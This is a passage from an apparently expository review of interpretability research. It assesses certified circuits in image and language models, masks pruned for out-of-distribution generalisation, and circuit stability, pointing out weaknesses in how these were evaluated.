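| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) | 13% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses and settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) | 27% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) | 65% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the categories | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) | 83% |

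These very large gains may overstate the circuits' robustness, because the test runs each circuit only on images of its own category. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100 per cent. Andrade and Konkle guarded against this in AlexNet by subtracting false alarms, but this test does not.

The ImageNet-O result suggests that the problem is real. The images in ImageNet-O show objects outside the network's 1,000 categories, so none of the network's answers can be correct. The score of 98 per cent apparently means that the circuits nearly always output their own category anyway. Running the crocodile circuit on pictures of other animals would show how much of the gain on the other sets has the same cause.

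The gains also depend on the model and on how the search scores channels. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 points. When the researchers scored ResNet-101's channels by activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 20 to 36 per cent.

Pictures of what the channels detect make the benefit more plausible. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels respond to watch faces, while many undecided ones respond to hands and wrists. Removing the wrist channels could well help a classifier recognise a watch on a table. But if the full model uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without those channels explains the model only partly.

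The evidence that circuit structure stays stable is more limited. The researchers searched for circuits again on each shifted dataset and compared them with the ImageNet circuits. Certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on ImageNet-O. However, the comparison used the circuit sizes at which certification had improved accuracy the most.

Repeating the procedure with 40 random seeds gave an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds changed only the random deletions, not the original images, so this figure mainly shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a reliable vote.

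### Smaller circuits in GPT-2 small

The language experiments are a better test of accuracy because they use 100 prompts to find each circuit, then test it on another 100 of the same kind and on 100 shifted prompts. They use EAP-IG to search for the circuits. The table again shows accuracy, with the share of edges kept in brackets.

| Task | Prompts | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
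|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Held-out | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.300) | 1.00 (0.129) |
| Indirect object | Shifted | 0.98 | 0.99 (0.800) | 1.00 (0.487) |
| Harder version | Held-out | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.200) | 1.00 (0.125) |
| Harder version | Shifted | 0.79 | 0.85 (0.300) | 0.91 (0.297) |
| Later year | Held-out | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.040) | 1.00 (0.010) |
| Later year | Shifted | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.040) | 1.00 (0.008) |

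Certification removes more than half the edges without reducing accuracy on the held-out indirect-object prompts. The certified circuit and the full model both answer all 100 prompts correctly, so they agree on every one. The certified circuit still has about 4,200 edges, while DiscoGP found circuits of just over 1,000 edges for the same task.

The circuit that scored 1.00 on the shifted prompts is a different one, with almost four times as many edges. For each row, the researchers reported the size with the highest accuracy, and for certified circuits they also chose the best of nine combinations of p and τ. Someone who had only ordinary prompts wouldn't know which circuit to choose. The gain from 0.98 to 1.00 also amounts to only two prompts.

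The shifted prompts add a distracting clause, such as "While Nicholas looked around the school, Jennifer talked about the snack". In both examples the paper prints, the giver's name occurs three times and the recipient's twice. A circuit that only counted names, as the three-edge circuit in the previous section probably does, could still answer correctly. A prompt in which both names occur equally often would better test whether the circuit does more than count.

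The certified radius for these circuits ranges from 8 to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts. The larger values require p = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37 per cent of runs. The description of the algorithm doesn't specify what the search does with an empty set. When a run has a single prompt, the vote favours edges that the search finds important on nearly every prompt taken alone. This would explain why replacing half the prompts makes so little difference, but it also makes the procedure more likely to drop edges that matter only on some prompts.

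### Masks trained to do better than the full model

On the harder shifted prompts, the certified circuit is right 91 per cent of the time and the full model 79 per cent, so the two disagree on at least 12 per cent of them. Some researchers aim for this kind of gain.

In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers that rely on misleading cues still contain subnetworks that don't rely on them. They proposed a "functional lottery ticket hypothesis", which says that the full network contains a subnetwork that performs better on shifted data. Le and colleagues' work on camels and deserts, described in the first section, has the same aim.

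Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, look for such a subnetwork by comparing several kinds of training image, such as photographs and cartoons, which they call domains. They freeze the weights of ResNet-50 and learn a mask with one entry per weight. For each weight, they check whether the slope of the loss has the same sign in different domains. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes in each domain, the weight's sensitivity is

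S = −(average of sign(gᵢ) · sign(gⱼ) over all pairs of domains).

With three domains, S is −1 when all the signs agree and 1/3 when one differs from the other two. The method subtracts a multiple of S from the weight's adjustable mask score, so it is more likely to keep weights whose slopes agree in sign. The loss rewards correct answers, and the test uses a domain that neither the weights nor the mask was fitted to.

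Across five datasets, the full model averaged 65.7 per cent on unseen domains. Masks that kept 80 or 60 per cent of the weights each averaged 65.9, a gain of only 0.2 points, and one that kept 20 per cent averaged 62.2. Some datasets improved more. On PACS, which has four domains, keeping 60 per cent of the weights gave 87.8 per cent. The paper lists the full model's PACS score as 85.7 in one table and 84.38 in another, so the improvement is either 2.1 or 3.4 points.

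The text also describes the mask that keeps 80 per cent of the weights as the best method on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs. But in the paper's table, that mask scores 53.2 per cent and the full model scores 54.2.

The sensitivity score may not explain the gains. When Sazdar and colleagues left it out, accuracy hardly changed unless the mask removed a large share of the weights. At the subnetwork sizes that did best on average, ordinary mask training on several domains may be enough.

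Suppose a full model mistakes 30 cows out of 100 for camels because they are standing on sand, and a masked version makes this mistake only 10 times. The masked version is the better classifier, but we can't use it to explain at least 20 of the full model's mistakes, because it doesn't make them. Their cause may lie in the parts that the mask removed. A better way to find the cause would be to restore those parts a few at a time and check when the mistakes return.

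### When a circuit should change

A circuit can also vary because the full model handles different inputs in different ways. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses this variation to study the full model. Sun scores every edge by how much removing it affects performance, without choosing a mask, then compares the edge rankings for different versions of a task. A high correlation between two rankings suggests that the model relies on the same edges for both versions.

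The first test used Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, to add numbers of one to eight digits. The rankings formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number generally fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order does not affect the sum. The model got 70 per cent of problems right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but 47 per cent when the order was reversed.

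This is a correlation, and low accuracy could itself make the edge scores less consistent. It also concerns how well the full model generalises, so it doesn't show that a circuit with stable edges will work on new inputs.

Sun also found that stability isn't always desirable. Adding brackets to an expression like "not not True" doesn't change its value, but it changed the ranking of edges in the language model phi-1.5, and the model's performance fell by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should process the bracketed version differently. The rankings changed there too, but accuracy held up much better.

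A certified circuit for such expressions could therefore omit edges the model needs. If only a few of the fitting examples contained brackets, the edges that handle brackets might be missing from many of the runs, and the vote would exclude them.
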